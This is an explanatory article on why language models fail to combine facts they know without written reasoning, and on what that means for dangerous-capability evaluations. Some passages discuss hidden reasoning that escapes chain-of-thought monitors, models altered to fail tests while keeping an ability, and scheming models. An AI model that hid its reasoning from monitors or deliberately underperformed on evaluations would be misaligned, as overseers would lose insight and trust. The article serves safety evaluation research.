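# Composition failures in AI models and what they mean for safety evaluations

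## What it means to have the parts and fail the whole

A composition failure occurs when an AI model can handle each part of a question or task separately but gets the whole wrong. Researchers study these failures mostly in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents. The failures matter for safety because developers often judge whether a model is dangerous by testing it on parts of a harmful task rather than the whole task.

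*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model may answer "86" when asked how old Tesla was when he died and "radon" when asked for element 86, but name some other element when asked the combined question. In that case, the model has both facts but does not use the first as the input to the second.

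### Components, hops and the compositionality gap

A component is one fact, skill or step that a larger question or task needs. Tesla's age at death is a component of the radon question, and finding a usable password might be a component of a network attack. Evaluators partly choose where to divide one component from the next. The LessWrong post tries to avoid questions such as the birthday of "the 17th US president", because that phrase appears so often beside the name Andrew Johnson that a model hardly has to look up the name, which makes the question closer to one step than two. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, break mathematics problems into intermediate steps and require a model to solve every one, so a finer breakdown makes the test stricter.

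When the components are facts, each lookup is called a hop. The radon question has two hops, because the second lookup needs the number that the first produces. That unstated middle answer, here 86, is called the bridge entity. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, give the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete it, a model has to get from the song to Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, and from him to his mother, Lula. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write the same structure as two functions. If f maps a person to their age at death and g maps a number to the element with that atomic number, then f(Tesla) = 86, g(86) = radon, and the full answer is g(f(Tesla)). A model that can compute f and g separately may still be unable to compute g(f(x)).

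Ofir Press and colleagues documented this shortfall in 2022 and called it the "compositionality gap". It is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose component facts it knows. If a model faces 100 two-hop questions, knows both facts for 60 of them, and gets 15 of those 60 wrong, the gap is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Questions with a missing fact are excluded because a wrong answer there isn't evidence about whether the model can combine facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick also word the definition in a way that divides by all 100 questions, which would give 15%, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a published gap.

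A model's ability to combine facts depends heavily on whether it may write before it answers. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought (the "CoT" in the LessWrong title), consists of the steps a model writes out before its answer. A model that has written "Tesla died at 86" already has the bridge entity, 86, and needs only one more lookup. If it must answer at once, it has to get from Tesla to 86 to radon inside the network. This hidden reasoning is hard to verify, since a model might produce the right element just from training data that mentioned the start and end of the chain together, without the bridge. People who build these tests therefore look for pairings that nobody is likely to have written down.

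By 1988, linguists had long used "compositionality" for the principle that a sentence's structure and the meanings of its words determine its meaning. That year, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn used a related idea to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that people who can think one thought can always think closely related ones, and that such networks do not account for this.

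### Four failures that look alike

A wrong answer to a composite question has at least four possible explanations, and the answer alone will not settle which is right.

The model may fail because it lacks one of the parts. Suppose it is asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. If it has learned that Tesla died at 76 instead of 86, it will answer osmium, element 76. It will have combined the steps correctly but started from a wrong age. Asking for Tesla's age at death separately exposes the mistake.

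In a subtler case, the model gets a component right only some of the time. It might give Tesla's age correctly under one wording and miss by a year under another. An evaluator who asks once and gets "86" will assume the model knows the fact, and will then attribute a wrong answer to the combined question to a failure of composition. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, raise this objection to the usual way of measuring the compositionality gap. They test each fact in several paraphrases, and keep a composite question only if the model gets the fact right every time and also answers each sub-question correctly on its own. They count only the remaining errors as composition failures, and treat that number as an upper limit because a garbled answer format or a distracting detail can also cause errors.

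In a composition failure proper, the model can do every component reliably but does not join them. It may not identify which steps the question needs, or it may identify them but fail to combine the results. Wang and colleagues separate these possibilities by adding help in stages. The model first gets the problem alone, then a list of the intermediate steps, then the list with the correct answer to each step. If the model succeeds once it has the list, its difficulty was in working out the steps. If it fails even with the answers, an unreliable intermediate step cannot be the reason. The final step, which turns the intermediate results into the answer, remains untested because testing it alone would give the answer away. Some apparent failures to combine may therefore be an inability to do that last step.

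The remaining explanation applies more to long tasks than to trivia. A model adding up the ages at death of 300 inventors may know every age, understand the sum, and lose the running total at the 140th name. Over enough steps, even a small chance of error at each one becomes a large chance of failure. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order), execution (carrying them out) and knowledge (information about the steps and how to combine them). They argue that other researchers have mistaken slips in execution for an inability to reason. Their own test isolates execution by supplying the plan and the knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs words with numbers and, at each turn, the words to look up, and it only has to keep a running total.

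"Composition failure" thus describes a pattern of scores, not its cause. The pattern appears when a model cannot combine its components, but also when it makes a mistake late in a long run, or when a component is unreliable and the evaluator tested it only once. A faulty grader can produce the same pattern. If marking software rejects a correct final answer because of its format, the results show that the model solved the steps but failed the whole problem. Wang and colleagues counted the failures again without the problems that a review flagged as grading errors, a check worth looking for in any study of this kind.

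The cause of a failure matters because different causes need different fixes. A model that lacks facts needs more knowledge, as Yu and colleagues point out, while one that cannot combine its facts needs better reasoning. The cause also matters for judging danger, because a model that already has all the components may need only room to write out its work, or software that organizes its notes, to complete the whole task.

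### Why evaluators test components

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's process. Evaluators first work out how a particular kind of attacker might cause harm. They then set a threshold, which is the level of ability at which access to the model would make that attacker significantly more dangerous than existing tools do. Finally, they choose proxy tasks, which are safe or affordable tasks that should track that ability, and score the model on them. A proxy task can be a multiple-choice exam, a set of open questions that a person marks, or a practical job for a model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. It can also be a trial with human participants that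 measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

Many of these are component tests, which score one skill or step in isolation. An end-to-end test requires the whole task. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend using tests of different scopes in most cases, but evaluators often can't test the whole task. Shah and colleagues give the example of a threshold at which a model can help an amateur build a bioweapon. Testing this directly would be unethical, but evaluators can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, likewise recommends proxy tasks because the direct test would be dangerous. Other end-to-end tests would be illegal, such as breaking into a real company's network,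 or slow and expensive. Laboratory work can take weeks of skilled labour, while a model can complete an exam in minutes.

Component tests are also more informative while models are still weak. Most threats require several capabilities, as Gekker and colleagues observe, and under pass/fail marking, a model that gets 90% of a process right but fails at the last step scores zero, just like a model that cannot begin. Scoring each step would distinguish the two. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with models that covertly work against their developers, describes a procedure based on this idea. Evaluators draw a graph of the capabilities that a threat depends on, devise tasks to test them, convert each result into a probability of success, and combine the probabilities into one overall estimate. If a task is so hard that every current model scores zero,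 they can split it into smaller steps and base the estimate on those.

Whether component scores are enough depends largely on who combines the steps. A model acting alone has to complete the whole task, but a person using a model for help can do the planning, carry results from one step to the next and catch mistakes. A model that handles single steps well may therefore already be dangerous enough when a person is using it. Gekker and colleagues match whole-task scoring to the threat from autonomous models, and step-by-step scoring to the threat from models that assist human attackers, for this reason.

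A score on a part or on the whole also depends on how hard the evaluators tried. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing power or training they use to bring out the best a model can do. Latent ability is what the model has but does not show under the test conditions. Shah and colleagues say the score should reflect what a motivated bad actor could get out of the model with comparable effort. An attacker who steals the model can remove its safeguards with further training, so a test of the safeguarded version may understate the risk. Someone may also find a better elicitation technique after release, when the developer has already chosen its protections. Active elicitation also helps expose a model that someone has altered to fail the test while keeping the ability. But elicitation can always be improved further, and Shah and colleagues leave open how much effort is appropriate.

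### Two opposite errors

Evaluators can overestimate a model by assuming that if it passes tests of the parts, it can do the whole task. For example, they might conclude that a model could carry out an attack because it answers exam questions on every stage of a laboratory procedure or solves a series of separate hacking exercises. They can also underestimate a model by treating failure at the whole task as a lack of ability. If it fails an end-to-end test, they might conclude that the danger is remote, only for the same model to succeed a month later when somebody gives it a better scaffold.

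Safety arguments rely on both inferences. Shah and colleagues count poor performance on proxy tasks as evidence that a model lacks the ability to cause the corresponding harm. *Safety Cases* argues that developers can easily show that a dangerous capability is present, by having the model succeed at an array of proxy tasks, but that showing one is absent is harder because a model might not reveal what it can do. It is right about absence, and its claim about presence holds when the proxy tasks require the model to combine the components as well as have them. If the tasks are exam questions, success shows that the model has the components, but it may still fail to combine them into an attack, just as it can fail to connect Tesla to radon.

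Gekker and colleagues warn that missing a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious consequences for safety. An evaluation that is too strict can needlessly hold back useful models and lose evaluators the trust they will need when a real danger appears.

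## Two-fact questions answered without written reasoning

Researchers have tested language models on two-hop trivia questions since 2022. In most of these tests, the model must answer without written reasoning. Models were bad at this for years and have recently become much better, although how much they improved depends on the questions and the prompts.

### The first measurements

Ofir Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap and measured it on GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models of several sizes. Their question set, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,700 two-hop questions in 17 categories. Each question starts with a famous person and uses the person's country or year of birth as the bridge entity. It might ask for the calling code of that country or the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. Press and colleagues assumed that the person and the final answer would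 rarely appear together in writing.

The gap did not shrink as the GPT-3 models grew, which can happen even if larger models answer more questions correctly. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 20 questions and gets 10 of those right, while a large model knows both facts for 60 and gets 30 right. The large model has three times as many correct answers, but both models miss half the questions for which they know the facts, so both have a gap of 50%. The GPT-3 results suggested that bigger models would know more without getting better at combining what they knew.

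### Ruling out shortcuts

A model can reach the right answer through two kinds of shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model could also give that answer because it associates an American actress with the United States, or because the United States is a good guess whenever a question asks for a country.

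They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, to see how common the first kind of shortcut was. For 85% of the questions in Compositional Celebrities, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document. This was true of every question in three categories, including the one that asks for a country's capital. These shared documents don't show that any model learned the shortcut, but some of the successes in the early tests may have involved no composition, in which case the true gap was larger than the measured one.

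Yang and colleagues built a stricter test called SOCRATES. They took pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and dropped those where the name reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" reveals the United States. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 questions. The companies behind most leading models don't publish their training data, so the search could only approximate it, but the main results held when the researchers extended the check to Google Search.

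The researchers also guarded against guessing during the test itself. If a model answered a question correctly, they asked it again with the person's name replaced by "the person". If the model still answered correctly, it could have been guessing, so they excluded that question from its score. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidates.

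The study tested 41 models and scored each only on questions for which it knew both facts. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, got 7.6% right without written reasoning, a compositionality gap of about 92%. With written reasoning, it got 92.8% right. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family when they had to answer immediately, but much better when they could write out their reasoning.

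The results also varied with the type of bridge entity. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the questions correctly when the bridge was a country and 5.7% when it was a year, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and 6.7%. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data, which could help even when no document contains both ends of the chain.

This makes the overall figure of 7.6% hard to interpret. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions (96%), largely because the document search removed many of the others. A test with equal numbers of country and year questions would have made the same models look far more capable. However, the country result is based on only 166 questions, before excluding any for guessing or missing knowledge.

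OLMo 7B, a small model, provides firmer evidence that hidden composition occurs. Its developers published all its training data in order, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that it had never seen the first and last items in a chain of facts together. OLMo learned both facts for 110 questions and answered 13 of the combined questions correctly at some point in training. In 12 of those cases, it had learned the separate facts first.

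Later measurements by Khandelwal and Pavlick weakened the claim that size makes no difference. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 39% for one with 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% to 49% between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The improvement tapered off as the models grew. The method differed from that of Press and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. GPT-4o had a gap of 49% on these questions, compared with about 92% on SOCRATES. The gap therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so a change over time means little unless both models were given the same test.

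### Newer models and longer chains

Ryan Greenblatt ran such a comparison in the January 2026 LessWrong post with the radon question. He used real facts because models are much worse at combining invented ones, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reported.

Greenblatt's questions start from a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The number then identifies something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus that number. A third hop might lead to the state's flower or the winner's day of birth. One three-hop question goes from the poet Alexander Pushkin to his age at death, 37, then to Nebraska, the 37th state, and then to its state flower,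 the goldenrod. Greenblatt chose the templates for these questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

He also checked that the questions were fair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the two-fact questions when it could write out its reasoning. So when it had to answer at once, nearly all its errors came from failing to combine facts it knew. This check covered only Opus 4.5, so missing knowledge may explain some of the older models' errors.

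GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% and 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on the four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so progress was not steady.

The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it, allowed at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Gemini could still have reasoned undetected if the service he used to access it didn't pass the reasoning on. He put the chance that this had seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%, partly because Gemini failed at tasks that are very hard without written reasoning.

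### Filler tokens and other changes to the prompt

Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 scored best when Greenblatt's prompts listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These filler tokens contain nothing about the question, and they are not written reasoning because the model doesn't write them. But a language model performs a round of computation for every token it reads, and later rounds can use the results of earlier ones, so the extra tokens may let it do more computation to work out the answer internally.

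| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much. In a related test that required adding two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the prompt contained the question once and 84.7% when it contained the question five times, even though the repetitions added no new information.

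When Greenblatt limited the two-hop questions to better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. He could not confidently explain the drop.

In a further experiment, Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt, as tables that listed every possible link. When he repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of those with four hops. Following a chain is therefore much easier when the model can read the links than when it must recall them, although matching table entries is also a simpler task. In another experiment, models did better at recalling and adding several separate numbers than at following chains with the same number of facts. This is presumably because they can look up all the numbers at once, whereas each hop in a chain depends on the one before it.

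### A prediction from 2023

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. He turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a forecasting site, about what models could do by 2026. The easier one required a model to add the atomic number of uranium, 92, to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, 76. The harder one required it to add Euler's age to the number of faces on a cube and name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which is lead.

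Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the easier question correctly in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro answered the harder question correctly 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% of the time without them, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did. Greenblatt concluded that both of Gao's claims were wrong.

Because these two questions had been public for three years, a model might have learned the answers from discussions of the forecast. Greenblatt's larger sets of similar questions are better evidence. They show that by early 2026, the best models could usually recall two numbers and add them. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% on questions of this kind, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0%. When the questions also required a final lookup, the models usually failed, with Opus 4.5 scoring 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 36.0%.

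### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Early tests suggested that, without written reasoning, it could solve competition mathematics problems that take people half an hour. Rohan Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained it on the test problems, so he tested Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions he made up. He wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times per model, for 540 samples from each model. He instructed the models to give the answer on their "very first token", and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any sample.

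One question asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra got it right every time and Sol never did. A longer version describes Japan's flag instead of naming sake, so the model must identify the country, then its national drink, then the grain. Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right 5% of the time.

Subramani also wrote a long question and then shortened it by supplying the answer to one link after another. The full version starts from Albert Einstein's birth city, goes to the longest river through that city, then to the last capital city along the river, then to the inventor that city's airport is named after. The model must count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number.

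| Starting point given in the question | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city, not named | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra's score falls as the chain gets longer, as one would expect if it actually works through the links and can manage only a limited number. Adding a hop about Einstein's birthplace cut the score from 62% to 20%, even though that fact is well known. Subramani's rough summary is that Astra can handle four or five hops when at least one involves a fairly obscure fact, while Sol can handle two or three.

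Those numbers are approximate. Subramani picked the questions himself, chose the most instructive ones to display and gave no error bars. With 20 attempts, a score of 20% is compatible with a true success rate of about 8% to 42%, and the difference between 62% and 70% could easily be chance. Running the same question 50 times also doesn't show how a model would do on other questions. He thinks the hop counts in his charts may be off by one. The overall difference between the models is much harder to dismiss, because Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts and often scored near 100% where Sol scored near zero.

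Subramani's tentative explanation is Astra's architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer, the standard kind of language model, passes each token through a stack of layers once, while a looped one sends its internal results back through some of the same layers. If a model stores a fact in an early layer but identifies the bridge entity only in a later one, it may be too late to look that fact up in the same pass, but a second pass would give the model another chance. Written reasoning also gives it another chance, but returns only one token at a time to the first layer, while a loop can return much more information.

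*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on the internal causes of two-hop failures, independently proposes looping as a remedy, which makes looping a more plausible explanation for the improvement. Sebastian Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and argues that it should not get the credit for Astra's quality, though he is writing about the model in general, not about chains of facts. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being more intelligent overall. He objects that this leaves out the mechanism, since something must allow the model to retrieve more facts in sequence. Astra and Sol differ in many respects, so comparing them can't show what looping contributed. Showing that would require two models trained in the same way, one with loops and one without.

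### Hidden reasoning measured in human time

Developers who read a model's written reasoning to catch harmful plans can miss plans the model forms without writing them down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Trivia questions are a narrow test of how well a model reasons without writing, so several groups have measured this across a wider range of tasks.

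One common measure is the time horizon. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person, plot the model's success rate against that time, and fit an S-shaped curve. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of three minutes means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people three minutes, however long the model itself spends on them.

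In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) applied this method to mathematics problems. He put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every nine months. However, the human times were only Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, would need.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended the work to 43 sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, using both measured and estimated human times. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Horizons doubled about once a year, roughly half as fast as they did on software tasks for models that can write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues say this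 is because most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

They extrapolated the trend to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. They also treated their measurements as a lower bound, because models trained to reason in writing are not usually asked to answer immediately, and better prompts might reveal more ability.

Astra appears to have passed the 2028 figure in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test on 37 of the same task sets and puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at 30 minutes using mathematics alone.

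The estimate from the 37 task sets is unreliable because the tasks were too easy. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, which left little evidence about the limits of its ability. A curve fitted to the 31 sets that require a short answer gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. To get a more believable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes instead, though this probably understates its ability.

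A commenter on the post objected to the imaginary tasks, arguing that the real data gave no reason to expect complete failure on tasks of two to four hours. He would say only that Astra's time horizon, if it has a well-defined one, is probably above 8 minutes. His conclusion is safer because the one-hour upper limit depends on made-up results. A single time horizon also hides how uneven Astra's abilities are. It scored 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles, up from 28% for GPT-5.5, but only 15% on KenKen number puzzles.

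The same tests included chains of lookups with the links supplied in the prompt. Astra answered all of these correctly, including chains of ten hops, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. In Subramani's test, where Astra had to recall the links, it became unreliable after about five hops. As with Opus 4.5, much of the difficulty of trivia chains seems to come from recalling the facts.

Neel Nanda has built a measure that avoids human times altogether. Nanda (2026), in *nocot-bench*, scores 284 models on tasks such as sudoku, chains of arithmetic and shortest paths, most of them generated by software at several levels of difficulty. Each model receives an ability score θ, and each level a difficulty b and a chance floor c, which is the score that guessing would produce. The model's probability of answering correctly is then

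P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If guessing gives 25% and a model's ability equals the difficulty of the level, the formula gives 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Nanda rescales ability, θ, so that each ten-point increase doubles the odds of solving a task, not counting lucky guesses. A response that contains reasoning counts as wrong. The software can generate harder versions of a task, so the measure should be easier to extend when the existing tasks become too easy for models.

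### How much the gap has narrowed

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from comparing models on the same test. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro in less than three years. On Subramani's questions, Astra far outperformed a model from the previous generation. Press and colleagues' finding may well have been right about the GPT-3 models, but it was a poor guide to how later models would perform. The later models differed in training data, training methods and sometimes architecture as well as size, so their progress doesn't show that size alone would have been enough.

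Better prompts account for only part of the rise. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-hop questions right without any filler, almost five times GPT-4's score. When Greenblatt compared a wide range of models, he used whichever method worked best for each one, whether filler tokens, a repeated question or the plain prompt. The older models still did much worse.

For an individual model, though, the prompt can change the conclusion. Opus 4 failed 83% of two-hop questions with the plain prompt, but 69% when the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300. Which addition helps also depends on the task. Adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, while adding as few as ten lowered its score by 14 points on a set of numerical questions about scheming.

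## Facts and skills taught separately

Researchers can rarely be certain that a model's training data never contained the two ends of a chain together, however carefully they search it. Inventing the facts removes that doubt. When researchers train a model on facts about people who don't exist, they control the text it is given about those people and which facts appear together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans did this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, which, as mentioned earlier, found that models struggle to combine invented facts.

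### Invented couples

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They turned the chains into questions and answers, gave each one 30 wordings, and fine-tuned four models on them: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

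For 450 of the chains, the training set included both single facts and the combined question, answered once with written reasoning and once immediately. These examples were meant to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, it included only the two single facts, in separate documents. The models were then tested on the combined questions about those 243.

All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning, but scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also tracked the loss, which rises as a model gives less probability to the right answer. The loss stayed about as high as it was for answers shuffled at random between questions, so the models were not leaning even slightly towards the right city.

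### Why the second lookup can come too late

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers only once, so which layers store a fact affects when the model can use it. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and earlier research suggests that a model stores each fact mostly in a few neighbouring ones.

Suppose the model has to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse. Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. If the marriage is stored around layer 10 and the birthplace around layer 20, the model can find Hay at layer 10 and then use Hay to find Showing at layer 20. If the positions are reversed, the model finds Hay only at layer 20, after it has passed the layer that links Hay to Showing. Later tokens can't use that earlier layer to look up Hay's birthplace either, because they can use a result only in layers above the one that produced it. Written reasoning and looping can both get around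 the problem by sending Hay through the earlier layers again.

This explanation is plausible for some failures, but it can't account for chance-level scores. If a model stored facts in random layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so a model limited only by layer order should get about 50% of the questions right. Balesni and colleagues treat 50% as a minimum because a model may store some facts in more than one place, but their models got about 0%.

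The researchers also put the facts in the right order within the model's layers. They trained Llama on the marriages while changing only layers 0 to 12, then on the birthplaces while changing only layers 12 to 24, and finally on the combined questions with every layer free to change. Accuracy without written reasoning did not improve, and the loss fell only slightly. The right order clearly wasn't enough, although the test wasn't perfectly clean because the staged training also weakened the model's recall of the single facts.

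The researchers next tried supervising the middle step. Ordinary training corrects a model only on the words it produces, so it can memorise an answer instead of working through the chain. They added a second training signal that rewarded Llama for representing the spouse internally, at layer 10, as soon as it had read the phrase describing the spouse. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so it had apparently memorised those middle answers too. The researchers acknowledge that the signal also covered only half of the task, because it rewarded Llama for finding Hay but not for using Hay in the second lookup.

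### When new facts do combine

Accuracy rose above chance when the researchers put both facts about a couple in the same training document. It also rose above chance when they skipped the fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with those of ten other couples.

The result from shared documents is weaker evidence of composition than it seems because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can learn to associate them directly. Accuracy held up when they separated the two facts with sentences about the couple's height and hobbies, but it fell when they inserted facts about three other couples. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance. Even the result with three other couples is ambiguous, because a model that had only learned which four cities appeared in Russ's document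 could guess the right one a quarter of the time.

Tests that combine invented facts with real ones provide much better evidence. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked who created her favourite language, which required the model to already know that Martin Odersky created Scala. They repeated this with 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, or roughly three in ten of those for which it knew both facts. No document could have linked Nadia to Odersky, so Llama must have used Scala as the intermediate step.

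Balesni and colleagues suspect that the invented chains fail because the model learns to use the bridge entity in two different ways. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay teaches it to produce "Hay" as an answer, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to start a lookup from "Hay". The internal pattern for producing the name may not work for starting the lookup, and writing the name down converts the first into the second. This doesn't explain why a real bridge such as Scala works better, which the researchers leave open.

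Any one of these experiments would have been misleading alone. The results with invented couples suggest that models cannot combine facts internally at all, which would reassure anyone who monitors written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues warn that this would be a spurious failure, caused by an artificial way of teaching facts. They also warn of spurious successes, in which a model answers questions about real facts from memory or by a shortcut and researchers credit it with reasoning. They recommend testing whether people can monitor an AI agent by giving it a complete task and checking whether a monitor catches its misbehaviour.

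### Two internal routes to an answer

Even a correct answer is not enough to tell whether the model went through the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge inside the model, using a technique that converts the internal state after each layer into the words it most resembles. They studied questions where Llama 3 3B got both the parts and the whole right.

On some tasks, the model represented the intermediate answer before the final one. When asked for the Spanish opposite of "bogus", for example, a model of this kind represents "authentic" in its middle layers and "auténtico" in later ones. On other tasks, the intermediate answer left no trace, as when Llama gave the birth year of a film's director without any sign of representing the director. In 82% of examples, there was either a strong trace of the intermediate answer or almost none.

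Whether the model went through the middle answer had little to do with whether it succeeded. Differences in how strongly the middle answer appeared accounted for only about 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The route depended much more on how the model represents words as points in a space with many dimensions. For some tasks, roughly the same shift in that space leads from any starting word to its final answer, and on those tasks the model tended to skip the middle answer. This relationship accounted for about 65% of the variation in route, and it was about as strong in the other models tested.

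The technique detects only what resembles a word, so a missing trace doesn't prove that the model never represented the director. Still, monitoring hidden reasoning by looking for intermediate steps would probably miss some of it. Composition is also harder to define when a model can skip the intermediate step. A model that has learned to go straight from a film to its director's year of birth gives the right answer, but it may fail on a new pair of relations.

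### What pretraining has to contain

Fine-tuning may be a poor way to teach facts that a model can combine, so Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, put invented facts in the pretraining data instead. They made up 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy, and details such as a birthday, home town and employer, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies. A typical test question asked for the birthday of someone's friend.

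After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, the model answered 97% of them correctly for people who had appeared only in separate biographies, but only about 1% of questions that combined facts. The 97% is an average, and in a related test on other people, the model correctly identified a person's friend 86% of the time. Failure to recall the friend therefore explains a little of the failure on combined questions, but far from all of it. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better.

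The researchers then tried nine formats for adding text to pretraining. They split the population in half, with friendships only within each half, and added text about one half only. Most of the formats stated combined facts. Some omitted the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", while others named the friend, Delia Crane. The text was written either as sentences or as database-style records. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about three-quarters of the half with added text and tested it on everyone else.

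| Extra text in pretraining | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend | 8% | 1% |
| Sentences that omit the friend | 62% | 1% |
| Records that name the friend | 8% | 2% |
| Records that omit the friend | 79% | 1% |
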